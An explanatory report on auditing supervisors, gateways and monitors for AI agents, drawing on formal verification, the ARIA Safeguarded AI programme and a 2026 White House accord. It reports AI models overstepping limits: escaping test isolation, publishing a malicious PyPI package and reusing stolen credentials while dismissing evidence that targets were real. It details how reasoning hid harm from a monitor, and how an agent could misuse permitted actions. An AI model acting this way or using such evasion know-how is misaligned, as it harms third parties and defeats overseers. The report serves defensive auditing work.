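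In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach for vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have an AI management system covering their data, model development, testing and monitoring, and would not need a new approval for each model update. This approach is reasonable for the robot's planner if the manufacturer measures and reports unsafe commands after every update, since an independent supervisor limits the damage. It would not be enough for a learned component inside the supervisor, because no second supervisor would catch its mistakes.

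## Applying the audit to supervisors of general-purpose AI agents

The warehouse robot's supervisor doesn't need information about how the planner works because the danger it guards against always takes the same form, an obstacle that is too close. A language-model agent can do harm in far more ways. Its language model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again. Deleting a file might be harmless tidying or might destroy the only copy of a firm's accounts, and no sensor can distinguish the two.

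Most of the audit still applies. The company that deploys the agent has to write testable claims, list its assumptions, find every path around the supervisor and protect the settings. But stopping an agent needs more thought than stopping a robot. If a supervisor halts an agent that is moving 500 customer records between databases, some records may end up in neither. The company should group such changes so that all of them take effect or none do, and the auditor should test this by stopping the agent at random moments.

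Random test demands also provide weaker evidence, because an agent's demands are not independent. The agent reads each refusal and may try something else, so the auditor should treat it as an attacker rather than a source of random errors.

### What can be proved about each component

Some parts of an agent's supervisor apply exact rules to things a program can read directly, such as an address, an amount of money or a stop signal. Others judge what an action means.

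| Component | Property that a proof can cover | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission gateway | It forwards a request only if a list permits it | Whether permitted requests are harmless |
| Network isolation | The firewall rules let no message from the agent reach an outside address | Whether these rules are in force, and whether the isolation software has a flaw |
| Spending limit | Payments never add up to more than the limit | Whether the purchases make sense |
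| Shutdown | After a stop signal, the gateway forwards nothing and the agent's program ends within a set time | Tasks the agent has already started on other machines |
| Log | The gateway records every request before forwarding it | Whether anyone reads the record in time |
| Monitor that judges meaning | No action runs until the monitor has approved it | Whether the monitor's judgement is right |

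Even the simplest of these rules is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may spend €1,000 and has spent €950 when it places two orders of €40 at the same moment. If the program checks each order separately, both pass, because each alone would bring the total to €990, but together they bring it to €1,030. An attempt to prove that the program enforces the limit would fail and expose the mistake. The programmer can fix it by reserving the money before approving an order.

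### A gateway with a list of permitted systems

Suppose the firm that runs the warehouse uses a language-model agent to organise robot repairs. The agent may write to the ordering system for spare parts, the maintenance calendar and a folder for its own notes. Its requests go through a gateway, a small program on a separate machine. The gateway holds the passwords for these systems, so the agent never has them.

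The property to prove is that every system the agent has changed is on the list. This is an invariant, like the one for the braking rule. It is true at the start, when the agent has changed nothing. With L for the list and r for any request, each later step must satisfy:

gateway forwards r ⇒ target(r) ∈ L

Each forwarded request can then change only a listed system, so the property survives any number of requests, whichever model writes them. To apply this result to the real network, the firm has to show four things:

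1. Every message from the agent's machine goes to the gateway and nowhere else.
2. The gateway forwards a request only if its target is on the list.
3. The system that receives the request is the one the gateway checked.
4. The agent cannot change the list, the gateway's program or its passwords, even through a listed system.

A tool such as SPARK can prove that the program follows the forwarding rule, because the program is small and the rule is exact. The other items depend largely on how the firm sets up its network. For example, the gateway might check the name "orders" while a directory on another machine translates that name into the wrong address. The gateway should therefore store fixed addresses and verify the receiving system's identity. The fourth item fails if the agent's notes are on the same server as the list and the agent can write to both.

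The firm also has to define "write". The gateway should treat every message to an outside system as a write, even a web search, because the search sends the agent's text to an outside company. The firm can give the agent copies of anything the agent only needs to read.

The trusted base includes the prover, the compiler, the gateway's operating system and processor, the network equipment, the software that isolates the agent's machine, and everyone who can edit the list. Isolation software sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment that July through a previously unknown flaw. If the maintenance agent escaped in the same way, the gateway's proof would remain valid, but the agent's requests would no longer pass through the gateway.

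The agent can also do a lot of harm using only the actions on the list. It could order 1,000 sets of brakes instead of ten, delete the maintenance calendar, or put confidential data in the comment field of an order. It could also record a brake inspection that nobody carried out, or use a note to persuade a technician to shorten a robot's stopping distance. The robot's own supervisor limits the last two harms because it measures the brakes at every stop and rejects unsigned settings, but no similar second check protects the firm's money and data.

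Narrower permissions help. The gateway could allow orders only up to €500 and forbid calendar deletions, and a tool could prove that it enforces both rules. But a rule such as "order only the parts that the robots need" requires judgement. The auditor should identify the worst possible use of each permitted operation, as in a hazard analysis.

### The test environments that were connected to the internet

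A proof of the gateway assumes that the agent's machine has no other connection. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that this kind of assumption had been false in some of its own security tests.

In its September account, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude's task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left a connection open, and neither company knew.

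In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. A gateway with PyPI on its list of allowed sites would have permitted the upload.

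The design sensibly called for fictional targets on a network with no outside access. An auditor who reviewed only the design would have concluded that the network was isolated, and a proof based on it would have been correct but irrelevant to the machines that ran the tests. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

It also puts some of the blame on the models. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and acted recklessly. In the audit's terms, the models produced the demands, and the supervisor that should have stopped them was missing.

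The incidents also took a long time to find. The earliest dates from January, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first review covered 141,006 runs and found six of the seven incidents. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six. But a single attempt to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have exposed the open connection before the test began.

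According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment and monitor each run in real time. They should also check that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way. Instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of saying it has no access. If that statement is false, the model has a reason to think the real internet is part of the simulation.

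For the maintenance agent, the auditor should copy the firewall rules from the running equipment and compare them with the rules in the proof. A tool can then check the copied rules against every possible address. Next, from the agent's machine, the auditor should try to reach an outside address, an unlisted internal system and the gateway's settings. All three attempts must fail. The firm should automate these attempts, repeat them whenever the agent starts or the network changes, and keep the agent switched off if any succeed.

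### How monitors performed on the same incidents

A monitor that judges meaning is usually another trained model that reads the agent's actions and decides whether they are harmful. Nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof, just as nobody can define which images show a person, so the evidence that a monitor works has to be statistical. Anthropic's results show how much that evidence can vary from case to case.

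Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the first three incidents. One was the classifier that checks proposed actions before they run in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in an incident with Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% in one with an internal research model. An auditor who had measured the classifier on the first two incidents would have badly overestimated its performance on the third.

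A different monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Hiding the reasoning from a monitor can make it miss harm. In the incident with the research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. The auditor should therefore ask for results both with and without the reasoning.

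The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models flagged more than 40% of the steps in all three incidents, and one flag is enough to end a session. But they flag legitimate security testing so often that Anthropic does not use them in such tests. False alarms therefore need a limit, as the robot's needless stops do.

Anthropic also reports that its newest monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch this behaviour. It built them after discovering the incidents, so an auditor should test them on cases their designers have not seen.

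### The case for proving AI systems safe

Some researchers want proofs to cover the consequences of an agent's actions as well as its permissions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made an ambitious version of this argument in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). It has four main premises:

1. A proof constrains even an AI far more intelligent than people, because intelligence cannot make the mathematically impossible happen.
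2. AI can search for the proofs and a small program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI.
3. Researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that is easier to verify.
4. Hardware can refuse to run a program that lacks a valid proof, and can erase its keys if someone tampers with it.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can build powerful AI that provably meets their requirements, and that no other approach guarantees control.

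The premise about finding proofs looks much stronger now than in 2023, since AI systems have written checked proofs millions of lines long. The first premise is true of the system described in the proof, which may differ from the one that is running. Extracting a network's knowledge as code is the least certain step, because even direct verification becomes difficult for networks much smaller than a modern language model. Attacks such as TEE.fail cast doubt on the hardware premise.

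*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a three-part framework that does not depend on understanding the network's internals. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a proved limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. In the small example of the robot's braking rule, the equations of motion are the world model, "no contact while moving" is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

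To guarantee the safety of a general-purpose agent in this way, four things have to be true:

- The world model includes every important consequence of the agent's actions.
- The specification rules out every unacceptable consequence.
- The verifier can find a proof quickly enough to be useful.
- The running system matches the one in the proof, and its assumptions remain true.

If all of these conditions hold, the agent is safe within the proved limit, even if nobody understands the network that controls it. Critics doubt that the conditions can hold outside narrow tasks.

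### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for strong guarantees about it. Defenders reply that a model can be cautious instead of exact. The robot's proof, for instance, needs only a lower bound on braking strength. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes models that can express uncertainty even where nobody knows the probabilities, and checks during operation that new observations still fit the model.

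This reply is convincing for brakes but much less so for people. Suppose an agent sends advice by email. If the world model allows for any reaction, the verifier can never approve a message, because some reader might do something disastrous. If the model excludes some reactions, the guarantee depends on a guess about human behaviour.

The objection to specifications is that people cannot write down everything they care about. An agent will satisfy the written rule and cause harm the rule does not mention, as with the maintenance agent and its 1,000 sets of brakes. Ammann accepts part of this point and says that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore supports tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how affected groups can agree on acceptable risks. Such tools may be enough for a power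 grid, where engineers already work with numerical limits on voltage and frequency, but they do not show that anyone can write a complete specification for a general-purpose agent.

Physical assumptions can also fail after the proof is finished, because parts wear out, attackers open the case or someone connects the wrong cable. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering. Ammann treats the problem as unsolved and writes that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question rather than another one. Anthropic's open internet connection is an example of such a mismatch.

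Defenders of formal verification can point to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In it, systems with formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers. One of these systems was a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is good evidence that proofs can make real software more secure. But the proofs covered exact properties of the software, and nobody had to specify what a general-purpose AI should do.

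### The change of direction at ARIA

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body. ARIA (2025) described the programme's aim as building "gatekeeper" AI, which would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper and put the money into proof tools instead. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

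ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat interface, on the assumption that high-risk models might not become openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in May 2026 that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

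ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These reasons concern timing and politics, so they do not refute the original framework. Still, the programme's first demonstrations will now be in software, where engineers can state many properties exactly. An auditor can reasonably demand a proof for a permission gateway today. If a company describes a general-purpose agent as "provably safe", the auditor should ask to see the world model and the specification first.

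### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the US administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four layers:

- internal controls on the models
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

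The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed in December on the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

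National Law Review points out that the accord also does not set the auditors' qualifications, rules on their independence, test methods or reporting requirements, and does not require companies to publish the results. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The company will also set its own minimum standards, which are not due until a month later, so an auditor who starts in December may have nothing to test against.

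One commitment is almost specific enough to audit. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". "Unexpected" is too vague to test, but a company could replace it with a list of permitted systems. Its auditor could then examine the gateway, the network and every path around them.

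### AI Assurance Levels

How much an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | Basis of the findings | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The most thorough current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
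| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

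The levels grade the audit and not the company, so an AAL-2 audit may well conclude that a company's controls are poor.

An AAL-1 auditor of the maintenance agent's gateway might study a copy of the settings sent by the firm. An AAL-2 auditor might copy the settings from the running equipment, interview the engineers and look for other agents that bypass the gateway. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that the firm had prepared one gateway for the audit and used another in its daily work, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. The robot's auditor can check for this by buying robots anonymously, but an auditor cannot buy a copy of an AI company's internal network.

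Anthropic's agreement with the independent evaluator METR is an example of deeper access. METR may examine records from outside the period of the four incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. For the maintenance agent, a new entry on the list or a changed firewall rule should reopen the audit of the gateway. A new language model would leave the gateway's proof valid, but the firm would have to remeasure the error rates of every monitor that judges meaning.
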